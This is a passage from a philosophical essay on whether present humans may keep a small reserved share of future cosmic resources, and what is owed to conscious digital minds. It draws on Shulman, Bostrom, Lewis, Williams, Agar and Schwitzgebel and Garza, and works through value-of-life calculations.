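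Bostrom's main estimate of γ is 0.26, with 0.15 and 0.35 as low and high alternatives. He derives these values from studies in health economics that typically put the exponent, 1 − γ, between 0.65 and 0.85. With γ at 0.26, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, and the highest acceptable risk in the simple model falls from 97 to about 93 per cent.

This calculation applies the formula to plain years, whereas Bostrom applies it to years already adjusted for quality and discounted for delay, usually at 3 per cent a year. Discounting reduces the value of a long life much more than γ does. Even if life after a successful launch is twice as good, it counts for only about 65 discounted QALYs, compared with about 18 for a life without superintelligence. With γ at 0.26, the long life is worth only about 2.6 times as much as the short one.

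For Shulman's future, suppose that all resources, divided among present humans, would give each of them ten trillion years (10¹³). A share of 0.01 per cent, a figure borrowed from a comparison of policies for the far future, would give each of them a billion (10⁹). Since they could expect about 40 more years anyway, we can ask how much of the possible gain over 40 years the small share secures:

Fraction secured = [U(10⁹) − U(40)] / [U(10¹³) − U(40)]

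| γ | Gain that the small share secures | Length of life that would secure half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every year counts equally) | 0.01 per cent | 5 trillion years |
| 0.26 (Bostrom's main estimate) | about 0.1 per cent | 3.9 trillion years |
| 0.35 (Bostrom's high estimate) | about 0.25 per cent | 3.4 trillion years |
| 0.585 (from the exponent of 0.415) | about 2 per cent | 1.9 trillion years |
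| 1 (logarithmic) | 65 per cent | 20 million years |
| 1.11 | 90 per cent | about 13,000 years |
| 2 | over 99.9999 per cent | 80 years |

On Bostrom's main estimate of γ, the claim that a small share secures nearly everything is far from true. A person with a billion guaranteed years would have about a thousandth of the possible gain. To secure 90 per cent of it, she would need about 87 per cent of the maximum number of years. Even if value were logarithmic in years, she would need about 7 per cent. For the small share to secure 90 per cent of the gain, γ would have to be more than four times Bostrom's main estimate and more than three times his high one.

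### Whether a steeper fall is plausible

A defender of the reply can fairly object that the estimates come from ordinary lifespans. A billion years is millions of times as long as anyone has lived, and a curve that fits the first century may be useless beyond it. Taken literally, a γ of 0.26 also implies strange preferences. A person guaranteed a billion years should trade them for a 1 in 900 chance of ten trillion, even if losing would leave her with an ordinary 40. Hardly anyone would accept that bet. They might refuse because they dislike gambling, but their refusal might also mean that the value of each extra year falls much faster over very long lives.

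Some evidence suggests that the rate of decline depends on the scale. In the survey of 5,367 people, the exponent was 0.403 for lifespans expressed in days but 0.654 for lifespans expressed in years. A true power curve would have the same exponent whatever the unit. The higher exponent for years weakens the reply because it means a slower decline, though the difference may only reflect the wording of the choices.

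Bostrom also tries an exponential function:

U(T) = (1 − e^(−κT)) / κ

He sets κ (kappa) at about 0.004, so that the exponential and power curves bend equally sharply at about 65 discounted QALYs. The two curves give broadly similar launch dates in most of the cases he examines, although the exponential curve can imply much more caution when a great deal of life is at stake. They differ far more for plain years. The exponential curve has a ceiling, and a thousand-year life already comes within 2 per cent of it, so a billion years secures almost 100 per cent of the gain. Under the power curve, it secures about 0.1 per cent. The power curve usually fits the survey data better, but that fit covers only a few decades and is a poor reason to trust the curve over a billion years.

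A ceiling of this kind would rescue Shulman's premise, but it has unpleasant implications for people who live a long time. A healthy woman who is 4,000 years old might have plans for the next century. On the exponential curve, all the life she could still have, however long, is worth less than 15 minutes of her first year. Someone who killed her painlessly would therefore take almost nothing from her. McMahan's account avoids this result because she is closely tied to her near future however old she is.

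Pure time discounting, which means caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later, would also support the premise. Bostrom uses annual rates of 1.5, 3 and 5 per cent. At 3 per cent, all of a person's life after the first thousand years is worth about a ten-thousandth of a second of life today. At 1.5 per cent, it is worth about 11 minutes. A billion years of life is then worth almost the same as ten trillion. But at 3 per cent, a person should also accept a billion years of misery, starting in a thousand years, in return for one more second of pleasure now. And if the discount is based on calendar time, it doesn't reduce the value of resources that let a digital person run faster and fit more experience into the near future.

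Both rescues would also justify a much smaller share than Shulman had in mind. If γ is 2, for example, a life of 4,000 years provides 99 per cent of the possible gain and needs only one part in 2.5 billion of the resources that would support ten trillion years. Extending that life to a billion years would add at most the remaining 1 per cent.

A contractualist might do better to argue that someone with a billion good years is so well off that her complaint about not having more has little urgency, even if more years would greatly benefit her. This argument is about fairness and doesn't depend on γ or on the claim that the small share secures nearly everything. It works well when the resources would otherwise go to someone with a serious need, but machines that feel nothing have no competing complaint.

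### What a count of years leaves out

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out much of what people want. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, and mostly their own years of well-being. He thinks their concerns for one another roughly cancel out, because old people might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people an earlier one for their parents' sake. He leaves out their concern for generations not yet born. Bostrom acknowledges this limit and leaves the impersonal perspective for future work, but Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this part first.

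Häggström suggests asking ordinary people how great a risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects that most would not answer 95, 20 or even 1 per cent, and would think the question crazy. He also thinks that anyone planning to take such a risk on humanity's behalf should first get the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom does not discuss this consent. Other critics add that people want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their society to be one they can understand.

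Suppose Häggström is right about the answers, and someone who cared only about her own years would just barely refuse a 1 per cent risk of immediate death in return for extending her remaining life from 40 years to 1,000. Her γ would then be about 0.997, and a billion years would give her about 64 per cent of the gain that ten trillion would bring. That is far better for the reply than Bostrom's estimate, but still well short of nearly all of the gain. She would also have little to gain in the first place, because 40 years would already give her about 92 per cent of the value of a ten-trillion-year life.

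More likely, people refuse because they care about things other than their own years. An AI catastrophe would kill their children and end projects they hope will outlive them. If so, their caution is poor evidence that extra years lose value quickly, but it is evidence against the assumption that present humans mainly want long lives for themselves. People who want other things from the future may not be satisfied with a billion years each.

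### New lives in place of longer ones

Lewis argues that extending human life is immoral because each extra year is worth less than the last. The universe can support only a finite amount of life, so if some people live much longer, fewer people can exist. If a year adds less value to an old life than to a new one, a total utilitarian should give that year to a new person.

With γ at 0.26, ten million lives of a hundred years each contain about 66 times as much value as one life of a billion years, although the total number of years is the same. A total utilitarian who accepts that figure will therefore object both to the unconscious machinery in Shulman's future and to how the small share that supports present humans is used, because that share produces far less welfare than it could. The more steeply the value of extra years falls on the contractualist's view, the more welfare is lost by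 supporting those long lives instead of many shorter ones.

However, the same formula favours ever shorter lives, since a hundred lives of one year score higher than one life of a hundred years. Lewis calls this problem "Logan's sprint" and answers that childhood is partly an investment in the richer goods of adult life, so the value of a life grows faster and faster at first and slows down only later. The best length is then neither very short nor very long, and he guesses about 50 to 60 years, because he would choose a certainty of living to 60 over a three-quarters chance of living to 80. Digital minds could undermine this answer. If designers could copy a mind after it had learned to enjoy life and before it had begun to tire of it, the copies would not need a childhood.

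Lewis also has an argument that does not require extra years to be worth less to the person who lives them. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. In Bostrom's example, a poor person may get more out of a hundred-dollar bill than a rich person would, but even if both would benefit equally, the poor person may have the stronger claim to it. Lewis suggests that people who never exist are worse off than people with good lives, and so have a stronger claim to years. He imagines ten people who must choose between one life of 700 years and ten lives of 70, without knowing which of them will exist. He thinks anyone at all cautious would choose the ten lives. This argument depends on the disputed idea that merely possible people can have claims or take part in a choice.

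Lewis admits that if each extra year were worth at least as much as the last, this would be a "show-stopper" for anyone not persuaded by the imagined lottery. He also agrees that life extension seems a very good thing if only people who already exist count. Shulman's contractualist can therefore accept that extra years lose value and still reject Lewis's conclusion, but only by denying possible people any say. If possible people had a say, ten million of them could each ask for a hundred of the billion years that would otherwise go to one person.

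## Whether present humans may keep a reserved share

Conscious digital minds, unlike possible people who are never created, might ask for part of a human's billion years, and they could fairly question why a few billion humans own so much.

### How large a small share is

In one of the divisions that Shulman and Bostrom consider, humans get 0.01 per cent of all resources and super-beneficiaries get the rest. Even this small share would be 10 million stars if a civilisation controlled 100 billion stars as bright as the Sun. Split equally among 8 billion people, it would give each person 1/800 of a star's output, or about 5 × 10²³ watts. All of humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so each person would have more than 20 billion times as much power as everyone alive today uses.

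A billion years of ordinary life would need far less energy than this share provides. An American's total energy use today averages about 10 kilowatts. The share would produce enough energy to sustain that rate for a billion years in less than a thousandth of a second, though storing the energy would be a separate problem. The last section's assumption that a share of this size would support each person for a billion years makes sense only if people live on a far grander scale than anyone does now, for instance as software running on vast amounts of hardware.

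If the machines that use the other 99.99 per cent feel nothing and have no interests, reserving a share for humans deprives nobody. It is then unclear, as it was under Scanlon's test, why humans should accept so little when the whole supply would give each of them twelve and a half stars.

If the other minds are conscious and poor, they go without whatever the humans keep. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If 120 digital minds can live on what one human needs, as in Shulman and Bostrom's example, each person's share could support about 600 billion trillion of them.

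### What the other minds could claim

Nozick devised the utility monster as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom accept that a simple utilitarian would transfer all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful, but they think most other reasonable views face a milder version of the problem. Even if nobody violates anyone's rights, beings that benefit more from resources may have a stronger claim to state aid and to things nobody owns yet.

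Workers in a low-welfare economy have lives that are only slightly good, so they are not utility monsters. But a transfer too small for a human to notice might let a worker near subsistence rest for an hour or escape deletion. Whether such transfers would keep having this effect depends on whether anyone limits copying.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with a universal basic income, which many people propose as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. To use invented figures, suppose a very rich society pays 8 billion people $30,000 a year each. A thousand digital minds with an equal right to the payment then begin doubling in number every week. They outnumber the humans after 23 weeks. Ten weeks later, an equal division of the same budget gives everyone about $28 a year, which might be enough to run a program but not to keep a person alive. Dividing the money by how much good it does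 would not help the humans either, because the amount that keeps a human alive for one more day might run a digital mind for a whole year.

To avoid this, the society would have to restrict copying or favour humans over minds with at least equal moral status and greater need. Shulman and Bostrom find restricting copying easier to defend than it first appears. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, societies would surely limit how many babies people made. Governments might require parents to post a bond that covered each child's needs, or issue permits up to a quota.

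Unlimited copying also weakens the case for handing over the humans' share, because the extra resources would soon support more workers, each as poor as before. A total utilitarian would welcome those workers if their lives were good. A contractualist who thinks merely possible minds have no claims would count only the brief benefit to workers who already existed.

If copying is under control, a contractualist compares one worker's complaint with one human's. Dividing the whole human share evenly among the workers would raise each worker's income by about 0.01 per cent and leave each human with nothing. No worker could reasonably insist on that. But a government could instead spend the money only on workers who are about to be deleted. A small fraction of one human's share would keep such a worker alive, and her objection to dying is far more serious than the human's objection to losing that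 fraction. The same argument applies to each further worker until the human has so little left that giving more would seriously harm them.

A contractualist could stop requiring these transfers sooner by considering how much the human loses from all of them together. Even so, a billion years at today's American standard of living would take so little energy that humans might have to give up nearly all of their share before they had a serious complaint.

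### Property and power

Many deontological theories, which judge acts by duties and rights as well as by results, do not require people to give their possessions to whoever would benefit most. Shulman and Bostrom note that such theories often treat giving away one's own property as admirable but optional, and consider it wrong to take other people's property to redistribute it.

This protects what present humans already own, which does not include any stars. Each person's 1/800 of a star would emit more than two million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. People would first have to claim these shares, and theories of property commonly allow claims to unowned things only if the claimants leave enough for others. Humans who claimed their shares before creating any workers could argue that they had left 99.99 per cent of the stars. Whether that is enough depends on how many minds have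 to live on the remainder, and those humans may have helped to decide that number.

A contractarian can defend a reserved share for humans without appealing to prior ownership. If humans are much more powerful than digital minds when the two sides strike a bargain, they can secure a correspondingly large share. Shulman and Bostrom object that this comes "perilously close" to the idea that might makes right. The contractarian approach also gives no guidance to a party who wants to help the weak whether or not they can offer anything in return.

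As with Gauthier's bargain, humans would lose their claim once they had nothing left to offer or threaten with. Bostrom argues that being fitter does not entitle a competitor to resources. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but their victory would not be a good thing. This argument works just as well against an appeal to bargaining power.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

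Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006) offers a gentler defence of putting humans first. Williams denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans are either more important than other creatures or insignificant. He argues only that humans matter more to us. When we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without first asking about their intelligence or any other quality.

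Critics call this preference for humans speciesism and compare it with racism and sexism. Williams argues that people defend it differently. When racists and sexists had to justify themselves, they usually added false claims about the intelligence or character of the people they were excluding, and those claims helped to keep the system going. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any such support. Williams concedes that the preference could still be a prejudice.

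He also observes that other animals cannot ask for a justification or understand one, whereas oppressed people eventually speak for themselves. Conscious digital workers would be much more like oppressed people in this respect. They could ask why humans own 10 million stars, and "because we are human" would sound to them like the answers oppressed groups have heard before.

As Grau (2016) explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Williams imagined aliens who could argue with us, who were wiser and better than us, and who concluded that the universe would improve if they removed our prejudices, or removed us. If the aliens were hostile, Williams thought the only question left to ask was "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011). He compared resisting them to a people defending its culture against a group that wants to absorb it. He knew well that such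 loyalties have encouraged lies and violence.

Julian Savulescu objects that species membership is arbitrary, since we probably wouldn't care if we discovered that half the people we know were made of silicon instead of carbon. Grau replies that this shows only that the biologist's concept of a species is the wrong one. In Grau's view, we care whether someone is a human being in the everyday sense, and our silicon neighbours obviously would be.

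This is a good reply to Savulescu, but it makes Williams's argument much less useful to anyone defending a reserved share. If silicon neighbours count as human, then an upload of someone's sister and the thousand copies of her who work in an office seem to count too. Nearly all the workers in Hanson's economy of emulated people are copies of this kind, so loyalty to humanity would be a reason to share with them.

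A set of university lecture notes, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, makes a different criticism. A person can judge from a human point of view that humans don't come first, without claiming to speak for the universe. Williams's argument against the cosmic viewpoint therefore doesn't settle which side a human being ought to take.

Savulescu accepts that someone may resist aliens who try to kill her for the sake of a better world, because self-interest gives her an independent reason to do so. But fighting for one's life is very different from keeping a surplus. Similarly, loyalty may justify rescuing a friend before a stranger, though it is a much weaker justification for letting strangers die when one could save them with almost no sacrifice.

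One could instead defend a reserved share by appealing to loyalty to a community. Most states treat their own citizens more generously than foreigners, even when the foreigners are poorer and would benefit more. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds might belong to our communities as administrators, advisers, factory workers and personal assistants. Many people would have closer ties to them than to humans on the other side of the world, so this kind of loyalty would not distinguish humans from digital minds.

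### Equal status and unequal shares

Shulman and Bostrom write that people should look at the history of similar positions before defending any special privilege for humans. People once widely supported doctrines that are now discredited, and used them to justify oppressing many human groups and abusing animals. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be like supporting a doctrine of racial supremacy.

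They suggest testing any arrangement against two principles that Bostrom proposed with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in what they run on. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, they have the same status if they differ only in how they came into existence. An upload therefore doesn't count for less than a biological human merely because it runs on silicon or was copied.

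Both principles concern moral status, though, and people of equal status can own very different amounts. Two citizens may have the same rights even if one inherits a fortune. Someone who accepts both principles could therefore still claim the stars for humans because humans got there first, though not because humans matter more.

The principles also apply only to minds that are alike. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat, and we may owe them very different things. These differences won't always favour humans, because a mind with greater needs or higher moral status might have a stronger claim than ours.

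Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether we would endorse an arrangement if it applied to non-digital minds in the same position. Limits on copying seem to pass this test, as does a rule that people who copy themselves must share their vote with their copies. It is less clear whether the reserved share does. Suppose 8 billion settlers claim 10 million stars, then fill the rest of the galaxy with human labourers who own nothing and live at the edge of subsistence. If the labourers needed as little energy as digital minds, each settler would have about 600 billion trillion times as much as each labourer. Few people would think this fair just because the settlers together had 0.01 per cent of the stars.

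Shulman and Bostrom offer an analogy more favorable to humans. Most people think it acceptable to protect minorities that are expensive to support, and their examples are the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Present humans could be another such minority, since their brains are slow and their bodies are expensive to maintain.

The examples rest on different reasons. We support elderly and disabled people because they need help, and because most of us expect to be old one day. Those reasons would justify giving humans what they need to live well, which other minds could easily provide, but not giving each human 1/800 of a star while workers are dying for lack of a watt. The Royal Family is closer to that case, since it is much richer than most of the people who support it, but the British public can vote for politicians who would end the arrangement. Shulman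 and Bostrom think the case for human privilege would be stronger if the digital minds endorsed it, although their creators might have designed them to do so.

### Avoiding rivals altogether

Humans could avoid all these disputes by never creating minds with competing claims. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, defends this policy for "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than persons. Shulman and Bostrom call something with superhuman moral status a "super-patient". Its interests would count for more than a human's even when they were no stronger.

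The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that there could be beings with a higher moral status than persons. He treats personhood as a threshold, so that once a being can reason about what to do and hold others accountable, reasoning better doesn't raise its status. Agar replies that there may be another threshold further up, just as a language school that puts students of different abilities in the same intermediate class can still have an advanced class. We already recognise three levels of moral status: that of rocks, that of animals such as sheep, and that of persons. He thinks there is probably a higher level, even if we are not clever enough to describe it. Agar accepts that generalising from only three levels has the usual weaknesses of an induction from little evidence.

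Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us exactly as we deserve, and he worries that this could include sacrificing us for their benefit. Most people accept that it can be right to sacrifice a few workers to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town. We do not allow researchers to sacrifice people merely to gain some great benefit, but we do allow them to sacrifice monkeys in experiments that may lead to new medicines. Agar calls such cases "supreme opportunities". Post-persons might be entitled to use us in the same way, and we would have no right to complain except about the earlier decision to create them. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, Agar concludes that we should avoid creating their needs by not creating them.

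Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, makes two main objections to Agar's argument. Agar bases the prediction that humans would end up worse off partly on how badly animals have done under humans. But humans often mistreat animals, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us. Morality might also require post-persons to compensate us for any harm. Even uncompensated harm might be outweighed. Douglas imagines a world of animals to which a godlike observer could add persons. The animals would be worse off, but the persons would often have rich and fulfilling lives, and it is not at all clear that adding them would be wrong. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) also objects that Agar's argument is biased in favour of ordinary persons.

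Most humans born long after the decision Agar objects to would not have existed without it, so the non-identity problem limits who could make his complaint. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on a strict person-affecting view, harm to those later humans would presumably give us no duty to avoid creating super-beneficiaries.

Agar's reasoning awkwardly implies that humans in Shulman's future who want nobody to dispute their share should surround themselves with machines that feel nothing. Such machines would never have a claim to the humans' share, which gives humans a reason to prefer them even to minds with wonderful lives. Agar allows that there might one day be enough for everyone, and 10 million stars would certainly be enough for 8 billion humans. But if post-persons could always benefit from more resources, they would always have a use for the humans' stars.

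### Later children and unequal portions

Shulman reserved the share for "current humans". A child born the day after the decision would then have nothing of her own, which is hard to justify to her. Giving every newborn a full equal portion, however, would shrink everyone's portion as the population grew. At 1 per cent growth a year, each person's portion would fall from 1/800 of a star to 10 kilowatts in about 4,550 years, a very short time for people who expect to live for a billion years.

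Parents could instead provide for children out of their own portions, much as Shulman and Bostrom's bond would require. This would keep the total fixed, and even a child with a hundred siblings would start life extremely rich. But people whose ancestors all had large families would eventually have much less than others, through no choice of their own.

Shulman and Bostrom think it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice. If it is a new person, the ontogeny principle gives it the same moral status as a child born with the same abilities and experiences. Humans then couldn't justify giving a portion to the child but not to the copy by claiming that copies matter less. A rule requiring anyone who creates a mind to give it part of her own portion would treat the child and the copy alike.

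Whether people should get equal portions of the reserved share depends on why humans may keep it. If the reason is existing ownership, people who own more today could expect more stars. If it is bargaining power, the most powerful could demand the most. A Scanlonian contractualist would probably start from equality, because nobody alive has done anything to deserve a star more than anyone else.

Inequality might still do little harm to the length or comfort of people's lives. If the richest 1 per cent took half of the share, each of them would have 1/16 of a star, and everyone else would have about 1/1,600 of a star. The danger to the others would be the power of neighbours who were a hundred times as rich. Someone left out entirely would have an overwhelming objection, since the rest would give up almost nothing by including her.

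### Whether the share would last

Over a billion years, even a very small annual risk is dangerous. If humans had a one in a million chance of losing their share each year, they would keep it for a million years on average, a thousandth of the time Shulman had in mind. For them to have a 90 per cent chance of keeping it for a billion years, the annual risk would have to be about one in 10 billion.

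Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that property rights and free markets would protect eudaemonic agents, who keep both consciousness and a taste for living:

- Powerful competitors might rob them, in a coup or a long series of small attacks, or persuade governments to pass laws that favour the competitors. Theft could go in both directions, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to gain from it overall.
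- Their own values might drift. Some eudaemonic agents, or their children, might come to care only about growth, and unless as many others changed in the opposite direction, the eudaemonic population would shrink. Bostrom suggests that a person could guard against this before altering her mind by giving a trusted friend, or a copy of herself, the power to reverse the change.
- Everyone might want eudaemonic life to continue and still leave it to others to pay. One person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends her money on something else, although all of them would prefer that everyone gave a little to a conservation fund.

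The eudaemonic agents might survive a war over resources. Rival coalitions would want allies, and advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently committed to one side. Eudaemonic agents who joined the winning coalition early enough could bargain for a guarantee that their allies could never break. Bostrom regards such a war as a wasteful and risky way to reach a settlement that everyone could have agreed to without fighting.

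Bostrom also considers preventing dangerous competitors from arising. Error-correcting codes could prevent accidental changes when minds are copied, but minds also change by learning and by combining with one another. Preventing those changes might require a society in which nobody could experiment. Some people alive today would also gladly give up leisure to make more copies of themselves, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

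The remaining option is to change which agents succeed. A government could ban the outsourcing of mental functions, but this would be expensive, because outsourcing would often be the most efficient way to get work done. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic agents. Firms would then outsource only where it was most profitable, and the subsidy could be high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive. Many of their competitors would be harmless or even useful to them, so the government would not need to eliminate those.

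This would work only if nobody could escape the tax. A country that taxed its most productive agents would fall behind countries that didn't, and might drop the policy once it foresaw this. Bostrom therefore thinks that long-term protection needs a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a self-enforcing moral code. To keep control across interstellar distances, a singleton could build a basic desire to obey its laws into every settler, and require settlers to do the same with their descendants. It could also postpone settlement until it knew how to make this reliable.

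Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could be dangerous, because an oppressive regime with no rivals might last forever. Present humans would trade the risk of slow defeat by competitors for the risk that the singleton protecting their share would one day take it.

Bostrom would still call the outcome a disaster even if the reserved share were perfectly secure, because of all the resources the competitors had used up. He wants eudaemonic agents to have as many resources as possible, or at the very least some, and the reserved share achieves only that minimum.

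A singleton strong enough to protect 0.01 per cent of a galaxy for a billion years could probably also decide how to use the rest. Present humans could then no longer say that competition had put the other 99.99 per cent out of reach, which is one of the best excuses for accepting so little. They would need a different reason for leaving the rest to minds that feel little or nothing.

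## What is owed to the minds that fill the future

If the minds that fill the future are conscious, they may object to it. Shulman's contractualist counted only present humans as parties, which was acceptable as long as all other minds were unconscious. The strength of the other minds' objections depends on how good their lives are and whether anyone could have given those same minds better lives.

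### Lives that are bad on balance

Most people think it would be wrong to create someone whose whole life would be miserable, but far fewer think a couple does wrong by deciding not to have a child who would have been happy. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the asymmetry. It is puzzling because if a person's future misery is a reason not to create her, her future happiness seems to be a reason to create her. Total utilitarians accept both reasons and reject the asymmetry.

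A comparison with promises makes the asymmetry less strange. We ought to keep the promises we make, but we don't have to make promises just so that more of them are kept. Similarly, we might owe a decent life to anyone we create without having any duty to create people. Contractualists can also explain the asymmetry by pointing out that a miserable mind can complain about its life, while a happy mind that is never created doesn't exist to complain.

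Shulman and Bostrom describe two ways of applying the asymmetry to digital minds. Under the first, which they associate with Johann Frick, we have strong reasons not to create minds with terrible lives, and present humans should make large sacrifices to avoid doing so. Under the second, which they associate with Teruji Thomas, we need not make the future as happy as possible, but we must keep its total welfare above zero, so happy minds can offset miserable ones.

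The two approaches can differ greatly in practice. In this report's opening example, workers with net-negative welfare used 99 per cent of all resources and brought total welfare down to −3.95. Moving about 3.8 per cent of all resources from those workers to the happiest possible minds would bring the total back to zero, but 96 per cent of the workers would remain, no better off. A contractualist of Scanlon's kind could not accept that the happier minds' welfare justifies the remaining workers' suffering, just as the pleasure of millions of football fans did not justify leaving the technician to suffer electric shocks.

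Most contractualists would say that minds with net-negative lives have a complaint. Under Scanlon's test, they have one if they can feel pain and weigh reasons. Rawls's parties would want to forbid such lives if they might have to live one. But a strict bargainer of Gauthier's kind would listen to minds used as workers only if they could withhold their labour, and employers who can edit the workers' motives could keep them from wanting to strike.

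The creators can't defend themselves by saying that the workers would otherwise never have existed, because existing is bad for these workers. The security of their own billion years does not excuse present humans from preventing such lives, or ending them when the workers ask, if they could do so.

### Lives that could not have been better

A mind whose life is slightly good has a weaker case for objecting, especially if no other choice would have given that same mind a better life. This is Parfit's non-identity problem, which made it hard for Hilary's blind son to object to being conceived in the summer. It arises for many other choices because, as Finneron-Burns explains, a woman releases a different egg each month. Anything that affects when people conceive, even going for a walk, can therefore change who is born.

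The non-identity problem takes a different form for software. A program that starts running in July can have the same mind as one that would have started in June, so a company could wait until it had better conditions to offer and arguably still benefit the same worker. Design choices matter more than timing, because a mind with much stronger pleasures or entirely different interests might be someone else. The problem therefore applies to traits so basic that changing them would have produced another mind, but not to long hours, loneliness or early deletion.

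Suppose designers build a mind that can feel only faint pleasure, and any happier mind would have been a different individual. Whether they wrong it depends partly on whether an act can wrong someone without making her worse off. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that it can. For example, a husband may wrong his wife by changing her restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table, even if she ends up no worse off.

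Bales also uses Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery. He thinks this is wrong even if the child's life is better than nothing and the couple could have had no other child. To explain why, he draws on Doran Smolkin's view that people wrong someone by creating her if her life will lack some of the central goods she needs to flourish. Autonomy, or being in charge of one's own life, is one of those goods.

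Bales argues that this view does not condemn parents who have children under a repressive government. In his view, such parents do not intend their children to be servile, and people have a broad right to raise children because doing so gives meaning to so many human lives. He doubts that anyone has a similar right to create AI systems.

On Smolkin's view, a low-welfare mind's complaint depends on why its life is only slightly good. The workers in Bostrom's All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario have no friendship, play or say in how they live, so their creators may well have wronged them. It is harder to see what complaint a mind would have if it had all these things but enjoyed them less than some other mind would have. Parents have no duty to have whichever child would be happiest, and *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza 2020) suggests that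 the same may be true of people who design minds.

Among futures with conscious minds, the contractualist reply is therefore strongest when the minds' lives contain the central goods and could not have gone better for them.

### Lives that humans could have improved

Improving the lives of many digital workers would probably cost little. Shulman and Bostrom point out that workers deleted to make way for newer versions may be mentally adult and able to live for a very long time if someone pays for their upkeep. If dying young is a great loss to someone who could have lived long, or is unfair when others live long lives, these minds would have an especially strong claim to more life or other compensation.

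We can compare that claim with a human's using the formula for the value of a long life, in which γ sets how quickly extra life loses value. Suppose a worker faces deletion after one year, and a present human gives up the last year of her billion-year life. The energy she would have used that year keeps the worker running for another 120 years, as in Shulman and Bostrom's example of relative living costs. The last two columns show the ratio of the worker's gain to the human's loss.

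| γ | Share of the possible gain that a billion years gives a human | Worker's gain relative to human's loss, if their years are equally good | The same, if the worker's years are a thousandth as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 per cent | 120 | 0.12 |
| 0.26 | about 0.1 per cent | about 10,000 | about 10 |
| 1 | 65 per cent | about 4.8 billion | about 4.8 million |
| 2 | over 99.9999 per cent | about 10¹⁸ | about 10¹⁵ |

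Shulman's contractualist needs a high γ, because at a low γ a small share leaves humans with only a small part of what they could have had. But at a high γ, the worker gains millions of times as much as the human loses, even if the worker's years are barely worth living. The human has the stronger complaint only when γ is close to zero and the worker's life is poor, and in that case a small share would not be enough for the human either. So the claim that extra years lose their value, which was meant to justify giving humans a small share, is also a strong argument against letting them keep everything.

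If γ is 2, for example, a human could keep just 4,000 of her billion years and lose only about 1 per cent of the possible gain.

The formula was meant to compare lives of different lengths for one person, so using it to compare two minds assumes that their welfare fits on one scale. McMahan's account of time-relative interests avoids the formula and at first also favours the worker. But once the human's shortened life is about to end, she will want her next year as much as the worker wants hers. The case for the worker then has to rest on fairness, since she has had one year and the human hundreds of millions. Humans might also be able to help without giving up any years, by living a little less grandly.

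Humans might reply that they would never have created the worker if they had known they would have to support her for 120 years. Nobody would accept a similar reply from parents who planned to stop feeding their child at the age of five. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that if AI systems owe their existence to us, we probably have more obligations to them than to human strangers. The reply does give humans a good reason not to create workers they are unwilling to support.

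### Minds designed to be content

Designers could try to avoid such complaints by creating minds that never make them. Shulman and Bostrom cautiously suggest that it is permissible to design digital minds to support special rights and privileges for humans, though they see why this might seem wrong. Parents and schools teach children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object to parents editing an embryo's genes to give their child particular loyalties, because the editing would bypass the child's own mind altogether.

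They think digital minds differ from children in two ways. Parents can leave a child's genes alone, whereas a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, and may as well choose ones with good consequences. An engineered child might also feel torn between the implanted loyalty and the rest of her character. But designers of a digital mind might be able to make its wish to respect humans' interests mild enough to cause no inner conflict and leave it free to pursue its own affairs.

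Shulman and Bostrom imagine a future where digital minds flourish alongside humans. Their defence is much less convincing for workers who live near subsistence and are designed not to mind it.

Petersen goes further in *The ethics of robot servitude* and defends designing robots that want to serve human ends. He rejects the usual view that this would be a new form of slavery. According to Schwitzgebel and Garza, he sees nothing wrong with creating such servants if they enjoy their work and would still want to do it after reflecting carefully.

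Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree. One of their examples is a talking cow that recommends its own rump to diners in a restaurant and looks forward to being eaten. The cow is as intelligent as the diners and would be bitterly disappointed if they ordered a salad. Schwitzgebel and Garza think its creators wronged it by making it value its life less than a diner's meal. They propose that designers who create minds with human moral status should give them a proper sense of their own worth.

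They also think such minds need a real chance to develop other values. They imagine a conscious probe whose first act is to set off on a three-day suicide mission into the Sun, which it regards as the free expression of its deepest values. A second probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other careers and eventually chooses the same mission. The two may think and feel alike by the end, but only the second has had time to work out what it cares about.

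This distinction applies to the workers in Hanson's economy. An unedited copy of a programmer who came to love her job after trying other things is like the second probe, because she remembers choosing that life. If an employer has edited a copy to remove all her other interests, her enthusiasm is much weaker evidence that the arrangement is fair to her.

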